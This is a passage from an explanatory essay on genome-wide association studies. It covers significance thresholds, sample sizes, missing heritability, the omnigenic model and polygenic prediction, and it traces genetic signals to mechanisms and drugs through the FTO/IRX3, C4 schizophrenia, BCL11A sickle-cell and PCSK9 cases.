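The genome-wide threshold of 5 in 100 million is 0.05 divided by a million tests. Risch and Merikangas arrived at a million by assuming that humans have 100,000 genes with five variants in each, and by counting both forms of every variant. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, but a million turned out to be a good estimate because neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so tests of the many millions of variants covered by chips and later methods overlap. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, used the consortium's data to measure how low a p-value chance alone would produce somewhere in the genome. They estimated that the threshold for the white British population should be about 7 in 100 million. Studies that include many rare variants need a stricter threshold, because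 rare variants overlap less. *Genealogy-based trait association with LOCATER boosts power at loci with allelic heterogeneity* calculates that its data required a threshold about seven times lower than the usual one.

The formula from the depression studies shows how much the threshold matters. With one true hypothesis for every 1,000 false ones and 20% power, only 0.4% of positive findings were true at p < 0.05. At the genome-wide threshold, the share is

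$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.001}{0.2 \times 0.001 + 0.00000005} \approx 99.98\%$$

or about one false finding for every 4,000 true ones. Even if only one hypothesis in 100,000 were true, about 98% of the findings would be. With 20% power, a significant result now multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 4 million instead of 4.

The consortium argued that the significance threshold should depend on how likely an association is beforehand and how much power the study has, rather than on the number of tests, as was usual. It guessed that a disease might have 10 detectable genes among a million independent regions. With 50% power and the consortium's threshold of 5 in 10 million, a study would then produce about 10 true findings for every false one. With a tenth of the power, it would produce as many false findings as true ones, so a small study needs a stricter threshold than a large one. The consortium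 complained that researchers tended to use looser thresholds for small studies.

A strict threshold also loses some real associations. Of the 21 signals from the consortium's standard tests, 15 would pass a threshold of 5 in 100 million. The six that would fail include the bipolar disorder signal, which got no support when the consortium enlarged the comparison group. They also include a Crohn's disease signal near the gene IRGM, which would narrowly miss the threshold but did replicate.

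### How many people a scan needs

A study's power to detect a variant depends on how much of the trait's variation the variant explains. For a trait such as blood pressure, researchers fit a line that relates the trait to the number of copies of the variant each person has (0, 1 or 2). They divide the slope by its standard error to get a test statistic, z. If the variant has no effect, z varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the variant explains a small share, q², of the variation, z varies around √(nq²), where n is the number of people. *Genome-Wide Scan for Five Brain Oscillatory Phenotypes Identifies a New QTL* gives the exact version, which divides nq² by 1 − q².

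To pass the genome-wide threshold, z has to be more than 5.45 away from zero. For this to happen in 80% of studies, its average has to be 0.84 beyond that, at 6.29. Therefore

$$nq^2 \approx 6.29^2 \approx 40, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx \frac{40}{q^2}$$

A genome-wide scan needs about 40,000 people to detect a variant that explains 0.1% of the variation in a trait, and about 400,000 to detect one that explains 0.01%. If the variant's two forms are equally common, each copy changes the trait by about 4.5% of a standard deviation in the first case and 1.4% in the second. Testing a single variant at p < 0.05 requires about a fifth as many people, but that is still about 80,000 for a variant that explains 0.01% of the variation.

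*Treatment- and population-specific genetic risk factors for anti-drug antibodies against interferon-beta* reports that 2,000 patients would give 80% power to detect a variant that explains 1.96% of the variation, which is close to the 2,041 patients the formula gives.

The variant on the chip is often only a neighbour of the causal one. If the squared correlation between the two is 0.5, the chip variant explains half as much of the variation, and the scan needs twice as many people. The formula is only approximate for diseases, but it shows roughly how exceptional CFH was. With 146 people and their slightly more lenient threshold, Klein and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a variant only if it explained about a fifth of the variation in disease status.

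### Ancestry, errors and replication

A strict threshold protects only against chance. It does not remove false associations that arise because patients and controls differ in ancestry, or because a laboratory handles their samples differently.

The consortium drew half of its controls from a study of people born in 1958 and half from blood donors, and processed the two groups' DNA differently. Before looking at any disease, it compared the two groups and found few significant differences, which suggested that recruitment and laboratory work had created few false signals. The consortium also excluded 153 people whose DNA indicated recent ancestry from outside Europe, and compared the rest across 12 regions of Britain. Thirteen places in the genome differed strongly between regions, mostly along a line from north-west to south-east, but none of the disease signals fell in them.

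Researchers who have measured the whole genome can also use the irrelevant variants as a check. Most variants have nothing to do with any particular disease, so most of the test statistics should look like chance results. If they are too large across the genome, something other than the disease must separate patients from controls. Geneticists express this excess as an inflation factor, where 1 means no excess. The consortium's factors were between 1.03 and 1.11. Geneticists also use the whole genome to summarize each person's ancestry in a few numbers, and adjust for these. This adjustment changed the consortium's results little.

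The second hit in the macular degeneration scan shows that measurement errors require other checks. The consortium inspected the raw readings behind every strong signal and rejected 638 variants whose readings did not separate clearly. It also checked whether neighbouring variants showed the same association, as they should if it is real. One variant was associated with rheumatoid arthritis only in women and had no close neighbours on the chip, so the consortium urged caution about it.

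Some errors will pass all of these checks, but a second sample, from other patients and preferably another laboratory, is less likely to contain the same ones. *Genetics of Common Polygenic Ischaemic Stroke* describes how geneticists came to expect replication in a second population before publication. Geneticists also began to share their data, as the consortium did, and *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* discusses adding people from public datasets to a study's control group. Sharing results can also reduce publication bias. If every group provides its results for every variant, a meta-analysis can include the negative ones, which candidate-gene researchers often left unpublished.

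### Scans that were too small

A genome-wide scan with a good threshold can still fail if it includes too few people, as happened with depression. Flint and Kendler reviewed nine scans and concluded that none had robustly identified a locus. The largest, published in 2013, had 9,240 patients and 9,519 controls. One scan reported a significant association, starting from only 353 patients, but none of the others found it, and Flint and Kendler considered it a likely false positive. A scan of depressive symptoms in 34,549 people produced one borderline result that had not replicated.

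Flint and Kendler estimated that detecting variants with odds ratios of 1.1 or less would require tens of thousands of patients. For a variant with a frequency of 50% and an odds ratio of 1.05, the sample-size formula gives about 67,000 patients and as many controls. Later scans confirmed that sample size had been the main problem. In 2025, an international consortium with several hundred thousand patients reported hundreds of associations with depression.

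Small studies fared worse in neuroscience. In a brain-wide association study, researchers measure features all over the brain, such as cortical thickness or how closely two regions' activity is linked, and test each for association with a trait such as cognitive ability. In 2022, Scott Marek and colleagues used very large collections of brain scans to show that most of these associations are so weak that detecting them reliably takes thousands of people. Many published studies had used a few dozen, and their results often failed to replicate.

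Suppose the true correlation between a brain measure and a trait is 0.1, which means the measure explains 1% of the variation. Even for a single test at p < 0.05, researchers need about 800 people for 80% power. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so any significant result will exaggerate the effect at least fourfold. If researchers also test many brain measures without a strict threshold, most of their positive results may be due to chance.

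Depression researchers and researchers running small brain-imaging studies both searched broadly with too few people. The depression researchers mostly found nothing, because their threshold filtered out real effects along with chance results. The imaging studies, which often used more lenient thresholds, produced findings that other researchers spent years trying to replicate.

### What dropping hypotheses contributed

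Geneticists could have made candidate-gene studies reliable without scanning the genome for associations. Border and colleagues ran a reliable one when they tested the 18 depression genes in very large samples. A genome-wide scan uses the same statistical test, and *Genetics of Common Polygenic Ischaemic Stroke* describes it as a large series of candidate-gene studies in one experiment. The scan is reliable mainly because of its strict threshold, large samples and replication.

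Scanning did make these habits harder to avoid. A researcher who tests one gene at a time can forget about the tests other groups ran, but half a million tests in a single study are hard to overlook. Most groups also couldn't collect large enough samples alone, so they had to pool their data and agree on methods.

The main benefit of dropping hypotheses was that geneticists could find associations where they would not otherwise have looked. *Child Development and Molecular Genetics* reports that more than 80% of the associations from genome-wide scans lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. One of the consortium's Crohn's disease signals was in a stretch of 1.2 million DNA letters that contains no known genes, so a researcher who chose genes by their function could not have chosen it.

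Theory remained useful for judging weaker results. A p-value of 0.0013 is little evidence for a variant that nobody had reason to suspect, but it strengthened the case for PPARG and KCNJ11, which already had support from diabetes drugs and earlier genetic studies.

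## Height and the discovery of thousands of tiny effects

Height suits genome-wide scans. It is easy to measure, so researchers can pool data from many studies, and twin and family studies put its heritability at about 80%. The first three scans together covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 loci, most of them not previously linked to height. But *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that the genes at these loci explained only about 5% of the variation in height.

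### Missing heritability

In 2008, the journalist Brendan Maher wrote in *Nature* about this gap, which other traits had too, and called it missing heritability. Geneticists proposed several explanations. The missing heritability might come from common variants with effects too small to pass the threshold, or from rare variants that the chips did not measure. Variants might also act in combination, which scans that test them one by one would miss. Family studies might have overestimated heritability, since relatives share environments as well as genes. Larger scans closed the gap slowly. In 2010, the GIANT consortium reported 180 loci from a study of more than 180,000 people. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* states that these loci explained only about 10% of the variation in height.

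The same year, Jian Yang and colleagues tested the first explanation without trying to identify any of the variants. They took 3,925 people who were not close relatives and asked whether pairs with slightly more similar DNA were also slightly more similar in height. To see how this works, scale everyone's height, y, and their count for each variant, z, to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The genetic similarity of two people, i and j, is their average match over m variants:

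$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_{ik}\,z_{jk}$$

If the variants together explain a share h² of the variation in height, then on average

$$y_i\,y_j = h^2 A_{ij}$$

and the slope of a line fitted through all the pairs estimates h². (Yang and colleagues used a more efficient method based on the same idea.) The similarity of two unrelated people seldom differs from zero by more than about 0.01, so a single pair reveals nothing. But 3,925 people form 7.7 million pairs.

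*Genome-wide association studies and genetic architecture of common human diseases* reports that common variants explained 45% of the variation in height, or 54% after correcting for the chip's incomplete coverage of the genome. More than half of the heritability therefore came from common variants, nearly all of which had effects too weak for the scans of the time to detect.

One weakness of the method is that distant cousins who do not know they are related may also have similar environments. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* applied the method to 14,419 African American adults and got almost the same result, 44.7%, but warned that hidden relatedness might bias such estimates.

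### A scan of 5.4 million people

If Yang and colleagues were right, larger scans would eventually find the variants. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies with 5.4 million participants, about three quarters of them of European ancestry, and found 12,111 independent associations at the genome-wide threshold. These variants explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry who had not taken part in the scan, but only 10–20% among people of other ancestries.

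Yengo and colleagues also reanalysed earlier scans and parts of their own data with the same method, so the counts below differ somewhat from those in the original papers:

| Data | People | Independent associations | Share of genome in associated loci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 scan | 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 2014 scan | 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 2018 scan | 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 2022, customers of 23andMe with European ancestry | 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
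| 2022, everyone with European ancestry | 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 2022, all ancestries | 5,314,291 | 12,111 | 21% |

Dividing 40% by 12,111 gives an average of 0.0033% of the variation per association. If the two forms of such a variant are equally common, each copy of the taller form adds a little over half a millimetre to a person's height. By the sample-size formula, a scan needs about 1.2 million people for an 80% chance of detecting it. A candidate-gene study with 1,000 people would get p < 0.05 for this variant 5.4% of the time, compared with 5% for a variant that has no effect. So even a researcher whose theory had picked out exactly the right variant would have learned almost nothing from the experiment.

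Yengo and colleagues checked their results in 49,160 Estonians. This sample was far too small to confirm most of the associations individually, so they compared the effects as a group. For variants that were not rare in Estonia, the original and Estonian effect estimates had a correlation of 0.93.

The 12,111 associations fall into 7,209 stretches of DNA, or loci, which average about 90,000 letters and together cover about 21% of the genome. The common variants in these loci account for essentially all of the heritability that common variants explain in people of European ancestry, and for more than 90% of it in the other groups. As a check, Yengo and colleagues drew loci around randomly chosen variants with similar properties, and these accounted for only 27% of that heritability, about what would be expected from the number of variants they contained. Future scans for common variants will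 therefore mostly find new associations inside known loci.

Theory would have given researchers some useful guidance about height. Yengo and colleagues found that 462 genes in which rare mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth were about 2.5 times as common near clustered associations as near isolated ones. The densest cluster, with 25 associations, lies around ACAN, a gene that doctors already knew from patients with unusually short stature. The 18 depression candidates, by contrast, were no more strongly associated with depression than the rest of the genome. But a nearby association is, by itself, weak support for a candidate height gene. Variants that Yengo and colleagues picked at random, matched for their likely function, lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a height association 55% of the time.

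The largest samples also added little to the general biology, because about 250,000 people were enough to identify the main groups of genes and biological pathways involved in height. Identifying individual genes and mapping all the loci took millions of people. Yengo and colleagues suggest that a scan as complete as theirs might need 35 million people for schizophrenia and 50 million for body mass index (BMI).

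### What whole genomes added

Common variants explain 40–50% of the variation in height, well short of the 80% from family studies. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, looked for the missing part in the complete genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry from UK Biobank. They measured 40 million variants, including some whose rarer form makes up only about one in 10,000 copies. They then compared how similar people were genetically with how similar they were in 34 traits, much as Yang and colleagues had done for height.

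The variants explained 71% of the variation in height, while Wainschtein and colleagues estimated a heritability of 88% from relatives in the same cohort. Across the 34 traits, the variants accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with 68 percentage points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. The two estimates did not differ significantly for 15 traits. The variants accounted for only about a third of the heritability estimated from relatives for the length of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes.

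These estimates depend on corrections. Tall people tend to have children with other tall people, which exaggerates some estimates. Wainschtein and colleagues' second method gave 86% for height before they corrected for this and 70% afterwards. Their estimates for education and intelligence were too high until they adjusted for where people were born. They also selected traits for which they detected a contribution from rare variants, so the average for rare variants may be too high.

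*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, from Astral Codex Ten, observes that both sides of the missing heritability debate think the study resolved it, but they disagree about what the answer is. They disagree partly about which heritability estimate the variants should match. For BMI, the variants explain 34% of the variation, and the estimate from relatives in UK Biobank is 39%, but twin studies usually give 70% or more. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* compares the study with two others that used different methods, and finds an average heritability of about 30% in all three. It argues that estimates from relatives include an unknown amount of environmental influence. Most of the missing heritability for height was real and lay in variants that early scans could not detect, but part of the missing heritability for some other traits may never have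 existed.

Researchers can estimate how much rare variants contribute to heritability without knowing which ones matter. Wainschtein and colleagues also scanned for individual associations and found 886 with rare variants, which explained an average of 11% of rare-variant heritability. Of those for height, 97% lay within 100,000 DNA letters of a known locus. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* also found that rare and common associations converge.

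### The omnigenic model

*Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts that the statistician R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that many small genetic effects can add up to a smoothly varying trait. But his model did not explain why so many genes should affect height.

*An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) pointed out that association signals for complex traits are spread across most of the genome, including near many genes with no obvious connection to the trait. *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits* (Pritchard, 2018) estimated that the 108 significant loci for schizophrenia account for about 10% of the variance that common variants explain, and that about half of all common variants show some association with the disorder.

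Boyle and colleagues called their explanation the omnigenic model. In this model, a small number of core genes act directly on the trait. For height, these might include genes that control cartilage growth. A cartilage cell also uses thousands of other genes, called peripheral genes. Genes regulate one another, often through intermediate genes, in networks so densely connected that a change in almost any active gene slightly alters the activity of some core gene. A variant that affects a peripheral gene therefore has a tiny indirect effect on height. Peripheral genes so outnumber core genes that their tiny effects add up to most of the heritability.

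If this is correct, a geneticist who traces an association to its gene will usually find a peripheral gene, and may learn more about how cells regulate genes in general than about height.

Wray and colleagues (2018), in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, thought most geneticists would accept the broad claim about gene regulation, but objected to the assumption that only a few core genes matter for each disease. In their view, the body's many backup mechanisms may make common diseases more complex than the model implies. They therefore argued against designing experiments around the search for core genes, and recommended more work on dividing patients into groups. A genome-wide scan alone cannot settle this dispute, because both views predict thousands of weak associations.

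Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, responded with a mathematical version. In simplified form, the genetic part of a trait is

$$Y = \sum_{j} \gamma_j\,(c_j + t_j)$$

where γⱼ is the effect of core gene j's activity on the trait, cⱼ is the influence of variants close to that gene, and tⱼ is the influence of variants elsewhere, which act through peripheral genes. If the same peripheral genes push many core genes in the same direction, the t terms reinforce one another, while the c terms remain independent. Suppose there are 100 core genes with equal effects, and distant variants cause 70% of the genetic variation in the activity of each. If the distant influences on different core genes are unrelated, they account for 70% of the trait's heritability. If the correlation between them is only 0.1, they account for 96%.

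This calculation shows that weak indirect effects could produce most of the heritability. It does not answer Wray and colleagues' objection, because it works just as well with 1,000 core genes as with 100.

*GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that even simple traits, such as the level of urate in the blood, are hugely polygenic. The scans did highlight core genes and pathways, but most of the heritability came from tens of thousands of other variants. Some geneticists had suggested that diseases are polygenic because each one involves many separate processes. Diabetes, for example, depends on body fat, blood lipids and the cells that make insulin. This cannot be the whole explanation, since urate levels are much simpler and still hugely polygenic.

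Researchers can also measure parts of the network directly. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they switch off genes one at a time and record how the activity of other genes changes in each cell. *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (Ota, Spence and colleagues, 2025) combined such data with genetic associations to build a graph of how genes influence three blood traits through the processes they regulate. The graph supports the idea that effects pass through regulatory networks, but three related blood traits cannot show whether most diseases have a small core of genes.

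The height results count against the most extreme version of the omnigenic model, in which a large enough scan would implicate every part of the genome. Nearly all the heritability from common variants lay in about a fifth of the genome. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* still calls the model well supported. That seems fair for its claims about widespread small effects and regulatory networks, but the evidence for a small set of core genes is much weaker.

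### Why the top of the list need not matter most

Even if core genes exist, researchers cannot find them by reading down the list of associations from the smallest p-value. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025), in *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, explain why. If each copy of a variant changes the trait by α, and the variant has frequency p, its share of the variation is proportional to

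$$2\alpha^2 p(1-p)$$

With a large enough sample, a scan ranks variants by the share of variation they explain, so a common variant with a weak effect can rank above a rare one with a strong effect. A variant that changes height by 2% of a standard deviation and has a frequency of 50% explains 0.02% of the variation in height. A variant that changes height by 5% of a standard deviation but has a frequency of 1% explains only 0.005%, so a scan would need about four times as many people to detect it.

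Natural selection makes such cases common. A variant that strongly affects height and also disrupts several organs tends to stay rare, because people who carry it have fewer surviving children. Spence and colleagues show that under a standard model of selection, a variant's average rank depends on its specificity rather than the size of its effect on height. Specificity is the variant's effect on height relative to its effects on all the traits that matter for survival and reproduction. Variants also become more or less common over the generations by chance, which adds to the problem.

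A burden test compares a trait between people who carry any rare variant that disables a given gene and people who carry none. These tests have biases too, for example towards long genes, which offer more places for a disabling mutation. A comparison of ordinary genome-wide scans with burden tests for 209 traits in UK Biobank found that only 26% of the genes identified by burden tests lay in the scans' top loci. For height, the gene NPR2 ranked second in the burden test but lay in only the 243rd locus in the scan, although mutations in it are known to cause short stature. The locus around HHIP, a gene involved in bone formation, ranked third in the scan, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁵, but showed essentially no signal in the burden test.

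Selection also complicates the omnigenic model. Core genes might contribute little to heritability both because peripheral genes outnumber them and because selection keeps their most damaging variants rare. Spence and colleagues suggest estimating a gene's importance by adding up the heritability from all the variants that act on it, since even variants that only slightly alter an important gene can affect the trait. In their data, this total matched an indirect measure of importance better than the burden tests did.

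### Prediction without explanation

Researchers can predict a trait from DNA without knowing which genes matter or why. A polygenic score based on Yengo and colleagues' 12,111 variants explains about 40% of the variation in height in people of European ancestry. A score based on about 1.1 million variants, most of which are not individually significant, explains 45%. This larger score is about as accurate as a prediction from the average height of a person's parents, and combining the two explains 55% of the variation.

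The score also explains about a third of the variation in height between siblings, so it does not just reflect ancestry or family background. But its predictions for individuals are imprecise. If heights in a group have a standard deviation of 7 cm, a score that explains 40% of the variation leaves an error with a standard deviation of 5.4 cm, so about one person in 15 will be more than 10 cm taller or shorter than predicted.

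A variant can improve the score without affecting height, as long as people tend to inherit it together with one that does. But those patterns of inheritance differ between populations. A variant that almost always accompanies the causal one in Europeans may often occur without it in people of African ancestry, and the causal variant itself may be more or less common. Yengo and colleagues' score explained only about 10% of the variation in people of mostly African ancestry. They estimate that up to 84% of the loss in accuracy compared with Europeans comes from differences in which variants occur together and how common they are. The variants' effects appeared broadly similar, with correlations between groups from 0.64 to 0.99.

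A score from a smaller but better-matched sample can therefore explain more of the variation. Yengo and colleagues built a score from only the 453 associations they had found in 294,000 people of mostly African ancestry, and it explained 8.5% of the variation in that group. The score from 9,863 associations in 4.1 million people of European ancestry explained 5.9% in one African-ancestry sample and 7.0% in another.

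## From a genetic signal to a mechanism or a drug

To explain a disease or design a drug, researchers have to know which variant matters, which gene it affects and in which cells. A genome-wide scan does not provide this information, so a polygenic score is not enough.

### Why a signal is not yet a gene

People have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. When the body makes an egg or a sperm cell, the two copies swap stretches of DNA, usually at one or a few places per chromosome. Two variants on the same chromosome therefore stay together until a swap separates them. The chance c that this happens in one generation is about 1% for variants a million DNA letters apart and about 0.01% for variants 10,000 letters apart.

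Let D be how much more often a letter at one position occurs on the same chromosome as a letter at the other than it would by chance. In a large population that mates at random, after t generations

$$D_t = D_0\,(1-c)^t$$

After 1,000 generations, 90% of the original D remains for variants 10,000 letters apart, but almost none for variants a million letters apart. Swaps also concentrate at certain places, so much of the genome consists of blocks of variants that people usually inherit together. Geneticists describe how closely two variants go together with the squared correlation

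$$r^2 = \frac{D^2}{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies of the two letters. If each letter has a frequency of 40%, they would occur together on 16% of chromosomes by chance. If they actually do so on 38%, D is 0.22 and r² is about 0.84.

The variant with the smallest p-value in a block is often not the causal one. Suppose the causal variant's test statistic, z, averages 10. A neighbour whose r² with it is 0.84 averages 9.2 and will have the larger z in about 2% of studies. With an r² of 0.98, this happens in about 24% of studies, and a study four times as large only reduces it to 8%. If two variants always occur together in a population, no sample from that population can show which one is causal.

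Even a researcher who has found the causal variant may not know which gene it affects. Most associations lie outside protein-coding sequence. A large majority of disease-associated variants lie in, or are linked to, regions where regulatory proteins can reach the DNA (Sinnott-Armstrong, Fields and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding genetic variants in context*). Some of these regions are enhancers, which control how active a gene is. DNA folds, so an enhancer can touch a gene hundreds of thousands of letters away and skip the genes in between. Many enhancers also work only in certain cells or at certain stages of development.

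In *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose the most likely gene for each signal and applied it to 100,526 scans. It chose the nearest gene 81% of the time. Almost half of these choices had no supporting evidence from a variant that alters the protein or affects how much of it cells make. On test cases with a known answer, the program found 65% of the right genes, and about 12% of its choices were wrong. A simpler rule, which picks a gene if the same signal also seems to affect that gene's activity, was wrong 65% of the time. The program may do worse on signals near genes nobody has studied closely.

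### FTO and obesity

One of the three type 2 diabetes signals in the Wellcome Trust consortium's 2007 scan lay in the FTO gene. Frayling, Timpson and colleagues replicated the signal in 3,757 other patients and 5,346 controls (*A Common Variant in the FTO Gene Is Associated with Body Mass*, 2007), but it disappeared when they adjusted for BMI, so the variant apparently raises the risk of diabetes by making people heavier. Adults with two copies of it, about 16% of the population, weighed about 3 kg more than those with none and had 1.67 times the odds of obesity. Earlier reports linking obesity to common variants in three other genes had not replicated widely.

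Geneticists had first found FTO in a mouse with fused toes, and its function was unknown. Frayling and colleagues found 45 other variants that were closely correlated with theirs, in a stretch of about 47,000 DNA letters. Most of this stretch consists of introns, the parts of a gene that cells cut out before they make a protein. The team sequenced the gene in 47 severely obese people and found no change to the protein that could explain the association. They therefore left open whether the variants acted on FTO, on its neighbour or on more distant genes.

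Many researchers nevertheless concentrated on FTO, and experiments on mice seemed to support this choice. According to *Obesity genetics in mouse and human*, mice without the gene had less fat, and mice with extra FTO ate more and became fatter. These experiments show that the gene can affect body weight, but not that the human variants act through it. The effects in mice also didn't closely match those in humans. Mice without FTO were shorter and had less lean tissue, whereas in nine-year-old children the human variant changed fat mass by 14% and lean mass by only 1%. *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* reports that studies of gene activity found no link between the variants and the activity of FTO.

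In March 2014, Smemo, Tena and colleagues reported in *Obesity-associated variants within FTO form long-range functional connections with IRX3* that the associated stretch of DNA controls IRX3, a gene about half a million letters away. In human brain samples, the obesity variants were associated with the activity of IRX3 but not of FTO. Mice without IRX3 weighed 25–30% less, mainly because they had less fat. Marcelo Nobrega, who led the work, said in The Scientist's *Another Obesity-Associated Gene* that earlier researchers "were looking at the wrong gene". The fused-toe mouse, which lacks six genes including IRX3, could have been a hint.

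The decisive experiment came eight years after the signal, in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans* (Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues, 2015). To find the right cells, the team checked 127 samples of different tissues and cell types for signs that the region was active, as *Systematic assays and resources for the functional annotation of non-coding variants* describes, and the results pointed to the precursors of fat cells. They then narrowed the signal down to a single letter of DNA. With a T at that position, a protein called ARID5B can bind to the DNA and keep both IRX3 and a neighbouring gene, IRX5, mostly inactive. With the risk letter, C, it cannot bind, so the two genes become more active and the cells store fat instead of burning it for heat. When the team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change the C to a T in a patient's fat cells, both genes became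 less active and heat production rose sevenfold.

Researchers still disagree about how this leads to obesity. Smemo and colleagues reproduced the effects of losing IRX3 by blocking it in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls appetite, while Claussnitzer and colleagues worked on fat cells. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes and Its Rare Variants are Associated with Human Obesity Risk* reports that IRX3 makes fat cells burn more energy, the opposite of what Claussnitzer and colleagues found. It also links rare variants in the gene to obesity, but with only 28 carriers and a p-value of 0.038, this evidence is weak for the same reasons as the evidence for the depression candidates. The claim that the region controls IRX3 and IRX5 has stronger support. *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry to cellular, metabolic, and organismal phenotypes in vivo* reports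 that deleting the corresponding DNA in mice changed the activity of both genes and reduced weight gain on a fatty diet. *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells* reports that the risk variant raises IRX3 activity only briefly, early in the development of fat cells. Experiments on different cells at different stages could therefore give different results.

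The program that Tsepilov and colleagues built still gives FTO as the likely causal gene for 126 diseases, more than almost any other gene.

### C4 and schizophrenia

In 2009, three large scans found an association between schizophrenia and the major histocompatibility complex, a region of chromosome 6 with many immune genes. People inherit variants in this region together across unusually long stretches of DNA, so the signal covered several million DNA letters and many genes.

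Aswin Sekar, Steven McCarroll and their colleagues traced part of it to C4 in 2016. C4 is a protein of the complement system, the same part of the immune system that geneticists had linked to macular degeneration. Its gene has two forms, C4A and C4B, and people differ in how many copies of each they have. Standard chips measure single letters and do not count copies, so Sekar and colleagues worked out which nearby letters accompany each common arrangement of the gene, and used them to infer the arrangements in 28,799 patients and 35,986 controls. They also measured how active the gene was in brain tissue from people who had died. Arrangements that produced more C4A carried a higher risk of schizophrenia, with odds about 1.3 times as high for the riskiest common arrangement as for the safest.

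Sekar and colleagues tested what C4 does in the brain. As the brain matures, it loses many of its synapses, and complement proteins mark some of them for immune cells to remove. Mice without C4 removed fewer synapses in part of the visual system, which suggested that too much C4A might cause the brain to remove too many. *Association of elevated levels of peripheral complement components with cortical thinning and impaired logical memory in drug-naïve patients with first-episode schizophrenia* cites later experiments in which mice with extra C4 had fewer synapses in the cortex and behaved abnormally.

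Researchers had considered both parts of this explanation before. *Emerging Roles of Complement in Psychiatric Disorders* recounts that Irwin Feinberg had proposed faulty removal of synapses as a cause of schizophrenia, based partly on the age at which the illness begins. Others had tested complement genes. For example, *Association of C1QB gene polymorphism with schizophrenia in Armenian population* (Zakharyan, Khoyetsyan and colleagues, 2011) examined four variants in genes for C1q, another complement protein. But according to *Complement System in Brain Architecture and Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, such studies gave unreliable or conflicting results because they were small or did not replicate. The theory was at least partly on the right track, but C4's effect is so weak that a study of a few hundred people would probably have missed it even if the researchers had counted copies of the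 gene.

It took seven years to get from the signal to a proposed mechanism. Experiments on mice support the link between C4 and the loss of synapses, but nobody has shown the last step, that losing synapses in this way causes schizophrenia in people. C4 is only one of many loci, and most people with the riskiest C4 arrangement never develop the illness.

### BCL11A and sickle-cell disease

Doctors already knew that sickle-cell disease comes from a single-letter change in the gene for part of adult haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. They also knew that fetal haemoglobin, which babies make before birth, does not contain the faulty part, and that patients who continue to make a lot of it have milder symptoms. Raising its level was therefore a possible remedy, but researchers did not know how the body switches from fetal to adult haemoglobin.

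In 2007, Stephan Menzel, Swee Lay Thein and their colleagues scanned the genomes of 179 people with unusually many or few red cells containing fetal haemoglobin. One signal was in BCL11A, a gene researchers knew mainly for its role in white blood cells and their cancers. The locus explained about 15% of the variation. A scan needs only about 270 people to detect an effect this large, by the earlier sample-size formula, and fewer if they are chosen from the two extremes.

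The decisive experiment came only about a year later, in December 2008. Vijay Sankaran, Stuart Orkin and their colleagues reduced the amount of BCL11A in developing human red blood cells, and the cells made much more fetal haemoglobin. In 2011, Orkin's group removed the BCL11A gene from the red cells of mice with sickle-cell disease, which corrected the disease.

Disabling BCL11A throughout the body would be dangerous, because other cells need it. In 2013, Daniel Bauer and colleagues found that the associated variants lie in an enhancer that raises the gene's activity in developing red cells but not in certain white cells. Because the scan had found a regulatory region instead of a change to the protein, doctors could cut the enhancer and leave the gene intact.

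The treatment, Casgevy, uses CRISPR to do this in blood stem cells that doctors take from the patient and later return. British regulators approved it for sickle-cell disease in November 2023, 16 years after the scan, and American regulators followed in December. Of the 31 patients that American regulators could evaluate, 29 went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

### PCSK9 and cholesterol

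PCSK9 became a drug target without a genome-wide scan of common variants. In some families, people have very high LDL cholesterol, which clogs their arteries and leads to early heart attacks. Geneticists knew of two genes that could cause this, but neither was responsible in some French families. Catherine Boileau's group traced DNA through these families and, in 1999, located the cause in a region of chromosome 1. In 2003, Marianne Abifadel, Boileau and their colleagues found mutations in a gene from that region, PCSK9. Nabil Seidah's group had recently discovered the protein this gene encodes while looking for new members of a family of enzymes.

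Several groups worked out within about a year what the protein does. In the decisive experiments, researchers made mice produce large amounts of PCSK9 in their livers. The livers lost most of their LDL receptors, which remove cholesterol from the blood, and blood cholesterol rose. Extra PCSK9 did not raise cholesterol in mice that had no LDL receptors to begin with.

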